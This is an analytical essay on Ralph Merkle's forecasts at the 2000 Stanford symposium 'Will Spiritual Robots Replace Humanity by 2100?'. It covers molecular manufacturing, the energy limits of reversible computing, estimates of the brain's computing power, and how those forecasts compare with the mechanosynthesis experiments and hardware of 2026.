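# Ralph Merkle's forecasts at the 2000 Stanford symposium "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?"

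## The symposium and the record of Merkle's talk

"Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" was a public symposium at Stanford University on the afternoon of Saturday, 1 April 2000. Douglas Hofstadter, the Indiana University cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organized and moderated it. He brought together eight people from computing, robotics, astronomy and journalism to argue over whether machines would overtake human beings within the century. One was Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer who had turned to nanotechnology. Merkle expected people to learn to build things atom by atom, and he expected this to produce computers enormously more powerful than any then in existence.

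Two books published in 1999 prompted the symposium: *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for the blind, and *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Both argued that computers would surpass people in the coming century. Three days before the symposium, the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart (2000) forwarded the announcement to a mailing list in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. In the announcement, the organizers insisted that the two books were not "the works of crackpots", but called their scenarios "surrealistic, science-fiction-like, and often shocking".

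They also wrote of technology marching to the "exponential drum" of Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore (later a founder of Intel) observed that the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling, about every two years in the usual version. This describes the industry's record and is not a law of physics, so it doesn't guarantee that the doubling will continue once silicon circuits can shrink no further. A nanotechnologist could speak to what might happen then.

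In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He traced his unease to the day in autumn 1998 when he met Kurzweil at a conference (Joy, 2000). The article raised tensions before the symposium, where both men were due to appear. Christine Peterson, executive director of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, told her members that "things may get a bit heated" and asked them to keep the tone friendly.

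Admission was free. One man, who drove 250 miles and took his seat at eleven for a one o'clock start, later put the overflow crowd at 700 to 800 in The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, on the website of the small Ceptual Institute. The announcement listed Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and the computer scientist John Holland as primary speakers. It listed Merkle among the "panel members", with Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, the astronomer Frank Drake and the computer scientist John Koza. Further down, it listed three main speakers and five panelists, so the line-up had presumably changed late. The panel members also gave short presentations, and the audience joined in for the last third of the afternoon.

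### The range of answers

Kurzweil and Moravec both expected machines to match people and then pass them, but by different routes. Kurzweil pointed to exponential growth in computing speed and to reverse-engineering the brain. Moravec described a robot vacuum cleaner that maps the house itself, then utility robots with arms, then four generations of general-purpose robots. The first generation would be about as clever as a lizard, the second about as clever as a mouse, the third able to rehearse its actions in a simulated world, and the fourth able to reason abstractly. He expected the whole sequence to take thirty or forty years.

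Holland, who invented genetic algorithms (programs that improve by a kind of breeding and selection), thought the theory of intelligence was too undeveloped to support such forecasts. Koza, the inventor of genetic programming, thought the amount of computing required was far too large. Joy wanted relinquishment, meaning that people should refrain from developing technologies judged too dangerous. Drake, who headed the SETI Institute, talked mainly about the search for signals from other civilizations.

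Only Kelly (2000), in *Spiritual Robots*, answered the question as put, and he said "no way". He took the symposium title's key words one at a time, starting from the end. He counted about 400 human generations since the first cities, and only four more until 2100. On "replace", he said that in biology one species very rarely replaces another. A new species usually inserts itself among the existing ones, which is why the earth has some two million species, and he expected machines to do the same. He took a calculator out of his pocket and pointed out that it was smarter at arithmetic than anyone in the room, but nobody felt threatened by it. He said there would be a million or two such minds, each superior in its own specialty, and people would be free to do whatever they wanted.

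In *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, the version he later wrote for his website, The Technium, Kelly put his central point more sharply, arguing that inventing a new niche is much easier than displacing the occupant of an old one. This argument concerns only replacement. Kelly conceded that there would be millions of superior machines, so he did not dispute forecasts of vast computing power. His analogy depends on each machine remaining a specialist. A single machine that could do most of what people do would fit poorly into a niche as narrow as the calculator's. Kelly gave no reason why such a machine couldn't be built, saying only that there was little point in copying a human mind when the traditional way of making one is so easy.

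The range of opinion was narrower than it looks because Hofstadter chose the speakers. He told the audience that he had stacked the deck, and those who heard him disagreed about which views he had left out. Ken Clements, an attendee, thought he meant the anti-technology movement. Three days after the event, Linksvayer (2000) corrected Clements in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, writing that the missing people were those who think only a living brain can be intelligent, a view that does not require opposing technology. Linksvayer had in mind someone like the philosopher John Searle, the best-known critic of the idea that running a program could amount to having a mind. The man from the Ceptual Institute agreed in substance, writing that the day was never meant to be a debate on whether an AI could be conscious.

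Stanford News Service's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia*, which announced an earlier series of Hofstadter's in 1997, described him as a vocal critic of several major AI projects. He seems to have wanted to move past whether machines could think and discuss what would become of "us" if they did. He would have preferred the title "Who will be we in 2100?", according to an attendee quoted the next day in More (2000), *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*. This matters for an account of Merkle because nobody on the platform was there to deny that enough computation of the right kind amounts to a mind, and the sceptics present objected on grounds of difficulty and danger.

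### Merkle in 2000

Merkle first became known for helping to invent public-key cryptography as a student. It lets two people who have never met agree on a secret over a line that anyone can tap. He submitted his first paper on it in the mid-1970s, and a reviewer rejected it as "not in the main stream of present cryptography thinking". The method became a foundation of internet security. According to *Nanotechnology & Cryogenics*, Coast to Coast AM's page for a radio programme on which he was a guest, Merkle took his doctorate at Stanford in 1979, joined the Xerox research centre PARC in 1988 and worked there on computational nanotechnology until 1999. He then became a principal fellow at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company. In 1998 he had shared the Feynman Prize for theoretical work in the field. Peterson called him "Foresight's own". The nanotechnology community was small, and Foresight Institute's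 *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists both Merkle and Joy among those present.

His subject was molecular manufacturing, which he also calls molecular nanotechnology. On his home page, Merkle describes its aim as cheaply making almost anything whose structure a designer can lay down molecule by molecule. This requires both control over where almost every atom goes and low cost. The low cost is harder to believe, because a machine that places atoms one at a time would take extremely long to make anything large enough to see. Merkle's solution is to have vast numbers of machines work at once. Either the machines build copies of themselves, or they use what he calls convergent assembly, in which they make tiny parts that other machines join into bigger parts, stage by stage, until they have a full-sized product.

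This has little to do with what people usually call "nanotechnology". Some years after the symposium, Merkle complained in *Why you should care about molecular nanotechnology* that people were applying the word to stain-resistant trousers, sun tan lotion and optical lithography, the standard way of making chips by projecting circuit patterns onto silicon. His complaint is fair, and progress in "nanotechnology" is not necessarily progress towards what he forecast.

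### What survives of the talk

Merkle's Stanford talk should be well documented, because he prepared a written text and the talk was filmed. TechNetCast, a webcaster connected with the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, put the symposium online in instalments, starting with Hofstadter's introduction. Steven (2000) reported the introduction's release on 27 May in *Stanford Spiritual Robots Webcast* and complained about the delay to the rest. Merkle's part was not yet online when Humanist's *spiritual robots replace us?* (2000), a notice to scholars of computing in the humanities, gave late June dates for the next instalments and an address for buying videotapes. The set was eventually completed, and Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* listed Merkle's presentation as part of it.

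Kelly's talk survives as a TechNetCast transcript, on a page that shows server errors in place of three video files. The text and recording of Merkle's talk are not easy to find today, so the remaining sources for it are the people who attended.

The shortest verdict came from spike, a member of the Extropians list, a mailing list of technological optimists. In *Re: Event on April 1*, spike thought that Joy had done an admirable job before a hostile audience and that "our own Ralph Merkle" had done a far better one. Spike was a supporter, though, and didn't say what Merkle argued. Linksvayer's post to the same list is more useful because he agreed with Merkle but still found him "extremely annoying", and complained that Merkle met Joy's points with wisecracks. Linksvayer also recorded one detail of the talk. Merkle asked who had heard of the broadcast architecture, a design in which tiny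 machines take their instructions from outside instead of carrying them on board, and almost no one raised a hand.

The Ceptual Institute's reporter leaned the other way. He admired Joy, and he took Merkle for a recruiter: the most "unabashed techno-industrialist" he had ever seen in action, with a wry smile and no interest in sentience. He has Merkle urging the audience to get to the front line of research before somebody with a different world view did. The words stand in quotation marks, but the reporter says himself that he is paraphrasing, so nobody should pass them on as Merkle's. He also has Merkle promising a machine in every home that would supply all material needs, like the replicator in *Star Trek*. (The fictional device makes goods on command. In Merkle's field a replicator is a machine that can build copies of itself, which is a different and more worrying thing.)

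Two witnesses with opposite sympathies agree that Merkle clashed with Joy and evaded at least some of his points, so this much is probably true. They agree on little else. Linksvayer thought the atmosphere "wasn't contentious at all", while the other witness saw Merkle and Joy tussle several times and the audience in "a minor frenzy". One account mentions the broadcast architecture and the other mentions the machine in every home, but neither mentions both.

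Neither account reports a forecast about computers from Merkle. Linksvayer sorted the speakers into two debates, one about how soon machine intelligence would arrive and one about relinquishment, and he put Merkle only in the second. But the accounts are not good enough to establish that Merkle said nothing about computing that day. Linksvayer's summary of Kelly matches the transcript well, even though he admits that thirst made him lose the thread for a while, but he gives Merkle's case barely a paragraph. The Ceptual Institute's writer was unreliable on figures. He has Moravec saying that computers stood at 10 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and needed 1,000 or more to mimic living things. Moravec actually said that 1,000 MIPS had already arrived and was about equal to a guppy. The same writer could easily have missed a figure from Merkle.

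### The argument in three steps

Merkle's argument about computers therefore has to come from what he wrote and said elsewhere. He argued that people will achieve molecular manufacturing, that it will yield computers with far more capacity than the human brain, and that software able to use that capacity will follow.

Merkle committed himself most plainly to the first step. He had been publishing on the subject since the start of the 1990s. On his home page, he calls such systems theoretical for now but says they "should revolutionize 21st century manufacturing", without giving a year.

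He was arguing the second step well before the symposium. In 1994 he presented molecular manufacturing as the successor to lithography at a Los Alamos conference on high-speed computing, and in 1998 he returned to smaller, faster and cheaper computers in an engineering journal. He made more vivid claims later. According to the summary in Art Bell Archive's *Nanotechnology and Cryonics* (2001), he said on the radio on 20 November 2001 that molecular machines could one day pack more computing power into a sugar cube than then existed in the entire world. In *Science, Technology, and Exaltation*, a keynote that connected nanotechnology with Mormon theology, Merkle (2015) spoke of computers billions of times more powerful than the supercomputers of the day. Both claims compare future computers with existing ones, and neither mentions the brain. A comparison with the brain requires an estimate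 of how much computing it does, a problem Merkle had taken up in 1989, when he wrote about how the brain's energy supply limits its computing power.

The third step is much harder to trace to any text by Merkle. No one who wrote about the Stanford talk attributes it to him, and his claims about the sugar cube and the supercomputers concern hardware. It is better to treat the step as a premise that the conclusion needs than as a dated forecast by Merkle. It was Kurzweil who said at the symposium that something like Moore's law applied to software as well. Linksvayer was eager to hear why, but when Holland asked, Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools.

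## Molecular manufacturing as the route to faster computers

In the 1990s, scanning probe microscopes, which scan a surface with a very fine tip, could already push single atoms around. In *Making smaller, faster, cheaper computers*, Merkle (1998) based his forecast on that ability and on replicators, which nobody had yet built.

### Building with reactive tools

Chemists usually mix ingredients and let the molecules collide at random. Merkle wanted to use mechanosynthesis, which means holding a reactive molecule and touching it to a chosen spot so that a bond forms only there. The engineer Eric Drexler had made the general idea famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, and Merkle worked on the chemistry.

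In *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (MIT Technology Review, 1997), Merkle explained how molecular manufacturing might produce diamond. A layer of hydrogen atoms normally keeps a diamond surface inert. The first tool is a pair of carbon atoms joined by a triple bond. One carbon is attached to a handle, and the other has an unused bond that attracts hydrogen strongly. A tiny robotic arm touches this tool to a hydrogen atom and pulls the atom off, then uses a fresh tool to remove the neighbouring one. The arm next lowers a tool carrying two more carbon atoms into the gap, where they bond to the surface and detach from the tool. Merkle proposed a third tool to insert single carbon atoms and a fourth to replace the hydrogen, making the finished surface inert again. He thought these four tools could build a wide range of stiff structures out of carbon and hydrogen.

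The arm would be about 100 nanometres long and contain a few million atoms. Heat makes everything shake at this scale, so the arm would have to be very stiff, and Merkle wanted to make it of diamond too. Building a diamond arm would itself require an arm, so he suggested using an improved microscope to make a crude first one, which would then make better ones.

A single arm would be useless for making anything large, so Merkle wanted a replicator. He pointed out that potatoes are full of intricate molecular machinery and still cost less than a dollar a pound, because a potato can make more potatoes. He calculated that a replicator that copies itself in about a day, using a few hundred million operations, must complete each operation in a fraction of a millisecond. The whole machine might contain billions of atoms with none out of place, so fewer than one operation in a billion can go wrong.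 Merkle admitted that chemists are pleased with a reaction that works 99 percent of the time, an error rate ten million times higher. Cells make only about one error in a billion when they copy DNA, but they need elaborate error correction to do it.

### Lithography did not run out on time

Merkle thought the computer industry would be forced toward molecular manufacturing. He compared lithography to building a car by throwing tools at it from more than a mile away. Designers had already proposed logic elements made of fewer than 1,000 atoms that each had to be in exactly the right place. In the 1997 article, he wrote that the industry would have to move beyond lithography "in a decade or so" for computers to keep improving at the same pace.

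This was a common opinion. Mark Reed, who chaired electrical engineering at Yale, wrote in *The Promise of Molecular Computing* (2000) that lithography was "fast approaching the limits of its capabilities". A column in MIT Technology Review (2000) cited 2014 as a widely accepted estimate of when silicon would reach its limits. But the columnist called the story that molecular computing would rescue the industry "a Big Lie", arguing that laboratories had demonstrated a single molecular switch but nobody had shown how to connect billions of them with wires a dozen atoms thick.

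The columnist was right to doubt that molecular manufacturing would rescue the chip industry, which turned out not to need rescuing. Physics Today (2014) described chipmakers' move from light with wavelengths of hundreds of nanometres to extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres, which the big manufacturers brought into mass production around 2019. Intel's Pentium 4, released in late 2000, had 42 million transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion on two large pieces of silicon joined together. That is nearly 5,000 times as many, or a doubling about every two years, although part of the increase comes from using more silicon. Factories still use lithography to make what they now call 2-nanometre chips (the name is a marketing label, not a measurement).

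Merkle was wrong about the schedule. He may still be right that lithography can never place every atom, but the industry has not needed it to in the quarter century since the symposium.

### The 10²⁵ forecast and its heat

Merkle's boldest numerical forecast predates the symposium by eleven years. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle, 1989), he wrote that "a mature nanotechnology" would surely give us a desktop computer doing 10²⁵ gate operations per second or more. He gave no date and didn't show how he got the figure. A gate operation is a very small step, such as combining two bits into one. Multiplying two long numbers takes thousands of them, so 10²⁵ isn't directly comparable with the speeds that manufacturers quote for today's machines.

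A computer this fast has a problem with heat. Take an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If the output is 0, there are three input pairs that could have produced it, and the gate has lost the information about which one it was. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that losing information has a minimum price. Erasing one bit gives off at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature *kT* is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules and ln 2 is about 0.69, so the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If every gate operation erases one bit, the desktop machine gives off

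10²⁵ per second × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules ≈ 29,000 watts.

This is the output of about 29 hairdryers, and it is the best case. Ordinary transistors use far more than the minimum.

Merkle knew about the problem when he made the forecast. Eleven days earlier he had posted a message, *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10\*\*-24 joules* (Merkle, 1989), comparing two proposed devices. Drexler's rod logic, a mechanical computer made of sliding rods one molecule thick, would use about 10⁻²¹ joules per operation, which still comes to 10 kilowatts at 10²⁵ operations per second. A superconducting device proposed by the physicist Konstantin Likharev would use a thousandth as much energy but had to run at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Merkle asked whether anyone knew of something better, and noted that any such device would have to be fully reversible.

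Reversible logic avoids the energy loss described by Landauer's principle by never erasing information. The standard example is the Fredkin gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first bit through unchanged and swaps the other two if the first is 1. Anyone who knows the outputs can work out the inputs, so the gate has erased nothing. Frank explains in *Introduction to Reversible Computing* that such a machine can also reuse part of the energy in its signals. The drawback is extra work, because the machine has to keep its intermediate results and later undo the steps that made them.

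Merkle published several designs for reversible logic in the early 1990s, both electronic and mechanical. In the abstract of *Reversible electronic logic using switches* (Merkle, 1993), he warned that heat would limit how densely designers could pack logic gates unless they cut the energy per operation dramatically. This was a good forecast, since heat is the main reason processor clock speeds have risen only slowly since the mid-2000s, after decades of faster growth. But chipmakers responded by putting more processors on each chip and improving their transistors rather than adopting reversible logic, which is still a research subject.

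### A computer made of links and joints

*Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018) describes the most detailed of his later designs. It uses only stiff bars and the pivots that connect them, without gears, springs or clutches.

The basic part is a lock, made of two hinged parallelograms joined by a bar. Each parallelogram can stand upright, which means 0, or lean over, which means 1. When one leans, the angle of the bar stops the other from moving, so either can be 1 but not both. The second part is a balance, a bar with a pivot at each end and one in the middle. If one end is attached to a locked part and something pushes the middle, only the other end can move. The direction of the push therefore depends on which lock was set earlier, which is a simple form of logic. Merkle and his co-authors showed how to combine locks and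 balances into a memory and a NAND gate, from which engineers can build any other logic. They also designed a Fredkin gate.

They then calculated how much energy would be lost to friction if the bars were carbon nanotubes and each pivot turned on single chemical bonds. One joint would lose about 2.4 × 10⁻²⁷ joules per operation at 100 million operations a second. A whole lock has several joints and would lose about ten times as much, or 2.4 × 10⁻²⁶ joules. This is about a hundred-thousandth of Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit.

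With these figures the 1989 forecast looks much less absurd. Doing 10²⁵ operations per second would take 10¹⁷ locks at that speed, and friction in them would dissipate about a quarter of a watt instead of 29 kilowatts. The paper includes a model of part of a gate, with 120,695 atoms in a block of about 27 by 32 by 7 nanometres. 10¹⁷ such blocks would fit in less than a cubic centimetre. But the quarter of a watt covers only friction in the joints. The clock that drives the locks would also have to recover nearly all the energy it puts in, and the paper lists imperfect recovery as a further source of loss.

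These figures also imply that Merkle's earlier estimate of a reversible computer's heat output was too low. In his 2015 keynote, he described a one-litre computer with 10¹⁸ logic elements running at a billion cycles a second. He said it would give off three million watts with ordinary logic, which is Landauer's minimum for 10²⁷ erasures a second, and a couple of watts with reversible logic. He didn't explain how, and told the audience, "It'll work, don't worry." Friction in these joints grows with speed, so each lock would lose ten times as much energy per cycle at a billion cycles a second as at 100 million. If each logic element is one lock, the computer would give off between 100 and 250 watts. That is about as much as a few incandescent light bulbs, so his conclusion still holds.

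When the paper appeared, nobody had built a working computer of this kind at any scale. The paper suggested trying it with bolts, pegboard and 3D-printed bars. It also estimated that existing methods for making microscopic machinery could fit the equivalent of 2,200 transistors, enough to match Intel's first microprocessor of 1971, on a piece of silicon 2.8 centimetres square. The very low energy figures require parts with every atom in place, so a computer that achieves them cannot be built until molecular manufacturing exists.

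### When it was supposed to arrive

Merkle's clearest early date is in Platt's 1993 magazine article *Nanotech*. In Platt's summary, which does not quote Merkle directly, Merkle thought that if people made the right decisions they "could see real results in maybe twenty years' time", or by about 2013. The copy on the Electronic Frontier Foundation's website has no publication date, but it comes from issue 1.6 of *Wired*, has a copyright line beginning in 1993, and refers to Drexler's 1986 book as seven years old. "Real results" could mean much less than a working factory.

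Merkle was more careful in the 1997 article, where he wrote that the ability to make such products was probably "a few decades away" and that the scientifically correct answer to when it would arrive was "I don't know". He then extended the historical trend in computer hardware and concluded that staying on schedule would require molecular manufacturing "by about 2010 or 2020". He was saying when the industry would need the technology, though people sometimes read this as a prediction, and he warned that no law of nature prevented the schedule from slipping. Some years after the symposium, in his essay on why people should care about the subject, Merkle answered the same question with "We don't know."

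In the 2015 keynote he was again willing to give a figure, saying it would take "another 20 years, something like that, 25 years", which means 2035 to 2040. The expected date was therefore at least as far away in 2015 as it had been in 1993.

Merkle explains delay by saying that progress depends on effort. He wrote in 1997 that the technology would come sooner if people pursued it systematically and much later if they waited for someone to discover it by chance. In the later essay he compared the technology to Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, an 1830s design for a programmable computer that had no successor for a century. This explanation makes his forecasts difficult to refute, because he can always say that people didn't try hard enough. But it has some merit. Merkle's list of his papers includes a 1991 theoretical study of the tool for pulling off hydrogen atoms, and a well-funded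 laboratory didn't report using a similar tool until 2025.

### Whether it could work at all

Many chemists thought the idea was delayed simply because it was wrong. Garfinkel's *Critique of Nanotechnology* (1990) collected their objections. One was that a robotic arm could easily pick up a single atom, because lone atoms stick to almost anything, but releasing it might take more energy than the machine had. The MIT chemist Robert Silbey (spelled "Silby" in the article) complained that Drexler treated molecules like rigid machine parts, when they vibrate and bend. Rick Danheiser, also a chemist at MIT, said that some of the structures Drexler had drawn couldn't exist.

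Drexler replied in the same issue that assemblers would generally position small reactive groups, rather than bare atoms, to within a tenth of a nanometre, and that each reaction would add one or several atoms. This answers the objection about sticky atoms, because a designer can choose a group that binds more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool. It doesn't address Danheiser's complaint, which was about particular drawings.

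The chemist David Jones objected that loose atoms would react instantly with air, water and the assemblers themselves. Merkle answered in the 1997 article that the work would take place in a vacuum or an inert gas, and that positioned tools don't react with the assembler for the same reason that a hot soldering iron doesn't burn the person holding it.

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering the football-shaped carbon molecule. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler would need a separate finger to control each atom near the reaction. He said there wasn't room for them all ("fat fingers") and that the atoms would stick to them ("sticky fingers"). Drexler, Merkle and several colleagues replied that year that nobody had proposed such fingers. They argued that a tool needs to hold only one reactive molecule,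 because the molecule's own structure keeps its other atoms in place. They cited ribosomes, which assemble proteins in cells, as proof that molecular machines can build things precisely.

Smalley changed his argument when he and Drexler exchanged letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. He accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but argued that enzymes work in water and that a water-based machine could not make most of the things Drexler had promised. Without an enzyme's guidance, he said, pushing two molecules together would rarely produce the desired reaction. Drexler answered that mechanical positioning would supply the guidance and that no liquid was necessary. This was a much better question than the earlier one about fingers, and only an experiment could settle it. Merkle later wrote that nobody had found a significant error in *Nanosystems*, Drexler's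 technical book of 1992, but even if that was true, it showed only that the idea had survived criticism on paper.

### What people have built by 2026

The experiments have begun. Merkle co-authored the main papers, which come from CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought the business in 2017 and funds the work jointly with the Canadian government. CBN owns a patent by Freitas, Merkle and colleagues, *Improved Systems and Methods for Mechanosynthesis*.

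In 1993 Merkle said that handling molecules with the scanning tunnelling microscopes of the day was "like trying to build a wristwatch with a sharpened stick". Such a microscope has a sharp metal tip, and researchers rarely know which atoms are at the end of it. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved this by giving the microscope a flat silicon tip and scattering tall molecules over the surface opposite. Each molecule stands on three legs and has a pair of carbon atoms on top, capped with iodine. As the flat tip passes over it, the molecule acts as the sharp point and produces an image of the tip. To use the molecule as a tool, the researchers remove the iodine with a voltage, line up the exposed carbon with one hydrogen atom on the silicon, turn the voltage off and bring the two together.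 In 27 of 28 trials the molecule pulled off a single hydrogen atom. Its reactive end is the same pair of triple-bonded carbons that Merkle described in 1997.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) then added atoms. They first used the microscope's voltage to clear two hydrogen atoms from the silicon, then pressed a carbon pair into the gap. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts. Their largest pattern is an X of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. They also attached new pairs on top of old ones to make chains of four carbons, a small start on building upwards from the surface.

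A third paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), is about removing silicon atoms. It reports that the original tool was unreliable on bare silicon, leaving its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. The researchers redesigned the tool with shorter legs and replaced the germanium atom under the carbon pair with carbon, which makes a stronger bond. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 attempts at 77 kelvin. They used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence.

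In Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the biography of Damian Allis, a principal scientist at CBN, credits the company with "resolving a feasibility debate" more than three decades old. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* is more careful. It describes the dispute as one over whether physics and chemistry permit reliable mechanical control of reactions outside the watery environment where enzymes work, and says the papers begin to answer it. On that narrow question, the papers are strong evidence against Smalley, because the reactions took place in a vacuum without enzymes and were guided by mechanical positioning.

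Cowie and colleagues are still a very long way from a factory. If each transfer succeeds 93 percent of the time and nobody repairs the mistakes, the chance of 100 successes in a row is about one in a thousand, and Merkle's robotic arm has a few million atoms. Even 100 successes in 100 attempts can't rule out a failure rate of two or three percent, and his replicator needs a rate below one in a billion. The work is also slow. They moved the tool closer by 50 trillionths of a metre at a time and took a new image after every attempt. Each tool molecule delivers one carbon pair, and then they have to find another.

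Other laboratories use a microscope to remove hydrogen from silicon and let phosphorus fill the gaps. They have made transistors from single atoms this way. None of this work includes a machine that builds another machine. Molecular manufacturing was still described as theoretical on Merkle's home page in September 2025, and that had not changed by the end of 2026.

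## From computing power to superhuman machines

Comparing Merkle's forecast of 10²⁵ gate operations per second with human abilities requires knowing roughly how much computing the brain does. Merkle tried to estimate this in the same 1989 article, using three methods.

### Three ways to measure a brain

The simplest way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count synapse operations. Merkle assumed that the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes a signal to another, and that each handles about 10 impulses per second. That gives about 10¹⁶ synapse operations per second.

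The second method starts from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because researchers understand it fairly well. Most of the cells that feed the optic nerve compare the brightness at the centre of a small patch with the brightness around it. Merkle guessed that each comparison takes 100 additions and that each cell makes 100 comparisons per second. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so the retina performs about 10¹⁰ additions per second. The brain has between 100 and 10,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina, so by this estimate it performs 10¹² to 10¹⁴ additions per second.

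Merkle noted that this agreed well with Moravec's figure. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) arrived at 10¹³ computer instructions per second, but he assumed only ten results per second from each fibre, a tenth of Merkle's rate. He then multiplied the retina's total by 10,000, a compromise because the brain has 1,000 times as many cells as the retina but 100,000 times its volume. The agreement isn't very reassuring when the inputs can vary this much.

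Merkle's third method was to ask how much computing the brain can afford. In an insulated nerve fibre, an impulse jumps between gaps in the insulation about a millimetre apart. Each jump discharges the fibre's membrane like a small capacitor, and the cell then has to recharge it. Merkle put the capacitance at 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads and the voltage at 0.11 volts, so one jump costs

½ × 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads × (0.11 volts)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

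The brain uses about 25 watts, of which Merkle allowed 10 for useful computation. Ten watts pays for 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second.

Merkle still had to convert jumps into synapse operations. A person can recognize a picture in about 100 milliseconds, which leaves time for at most 100 synapses at a millisecond each. The signal travels roughly 100 millimetres in that time, so he concluded that there is about one synapse per millimetre. This is the weakest part of the calculation because it follows a single path through the brain, while a real nerve fibre branches and can deliver the same impulse to thousands of cells.

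Putting the three results together, he gave the brain a raw power of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ "operations" per second. The quotation marks are his.

### A billion to a trillion people

A machine doing 10²⁵ operations per second would equal a billion brains if a brain does 10¹⁶, or a trillion if a brain does 10¹³. Merkle therefore wrote that a single desktop computer would have "abilities equivalent to a billion to a trillion human beings".

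However, the figure of 10²⁵ is for gate operations, while the figures for the brain are for synapse operations, each of which involves much more computation. When an impulse reaches a synapse, the receiving cell adds it to a running total, weighted by the strength of the synapse. A digital circuit doing the same job has to multiply and add numbers, which can easily take hundreds of gate operations. At 1,000 gate operations per synapse operation, the desktop computer would have the computing power of between a million and a billion human brains.

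Merkle knew that his units differed. He said additions seemed "more powerful" than synapse operations, so it was no surprise that the brain did fewer of them. But if so, his figure of a trillion comes from the end of the range where each operation is most powerful and would need the most gates to imitate.

The argument has a factor of a billion to spare, so losing a factor of 1,000 hardly matters. A more serious problem is the inference from how many operations a machine can perform to what it can achieve. A million copies of one program all contain the same knowledge, and many problems can't be solved without waiting for the results of an experiment, however fast anyone thinks.

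### The hardware of 2026

Merkle expected computers to overtake the brain's operation count "soon", and pointed to a parallel supercomputer that IBM was then building. He thought molecular manufacturing was necessary only for reaching vastly more computing power than a single brain has.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, revisited the question for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. Two of his methods resemble Merkle's. One scales up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, and the other uses the brain's energy budget, though with Landauer's minimum in place of the energy used by a nerve impulse. He measured computing power in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. He thought it more likely than not that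 10¹⁵ of these per second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and saw a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. He also warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on any of this.

A single chip now exceeds his central figure. NVIDIA gives a combined speed for 40,000 of its Rubin processors, its new generation for 2026, which works out to about 4 × 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second per processor on 16-bit numbers. On less precise 8-bit numbers, the speed is about 1.75 × 10¹⁶. The advertised speed is higher, at 5 × 10¹⁶, but it is for 4-bit numbers, and Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on such chips, marks it as "sparse", meaning that it depends on skipping some of the arithmetic.

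These are peak speeds, and matching a brain also takes memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, each Rubin processor has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, or about 2.3 × 10¹² bits. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) cites estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bits for the brain, at roughly one bit per synapse. So one chip has the brain's speed but between a quarter and a four-hundredth of its memory.

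Companies use these chips by the hundred thousand. The research group Epoch AI measures data centres in multiples of an older NVIDIA chip, the H100, which it rates in the method note to *Largest AI Data Center* at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. On 28 October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, at 764,000 H100 equivalents and 618 megawatts. That comes to

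764,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second.

By Carlsmith's central estimate, this equals the computing power of 1.5 million human brains, if 8-bit arithmetic is good enough. Each brain's worth of computing uses about 400 watts, compared with 25 watts for a human brain.

No desktop computer yet comes close to the one Merkle forecast. If an 8-bit operation takes a few hundred gate operations, even the whole Abilene site performs only roughly 10²³ to 10²⁴ gate operations per second, a hundredth to a tenth of what he expected on a desk. Data centres may close that gap. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

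### The missing software

In his 1989 article, Merkle mentioned the third step of the argument only in a parenthesis, where he wrote that "we will also eventually be able to" write software to exploit such hardware. He gave no date for this and no reason to expect it.

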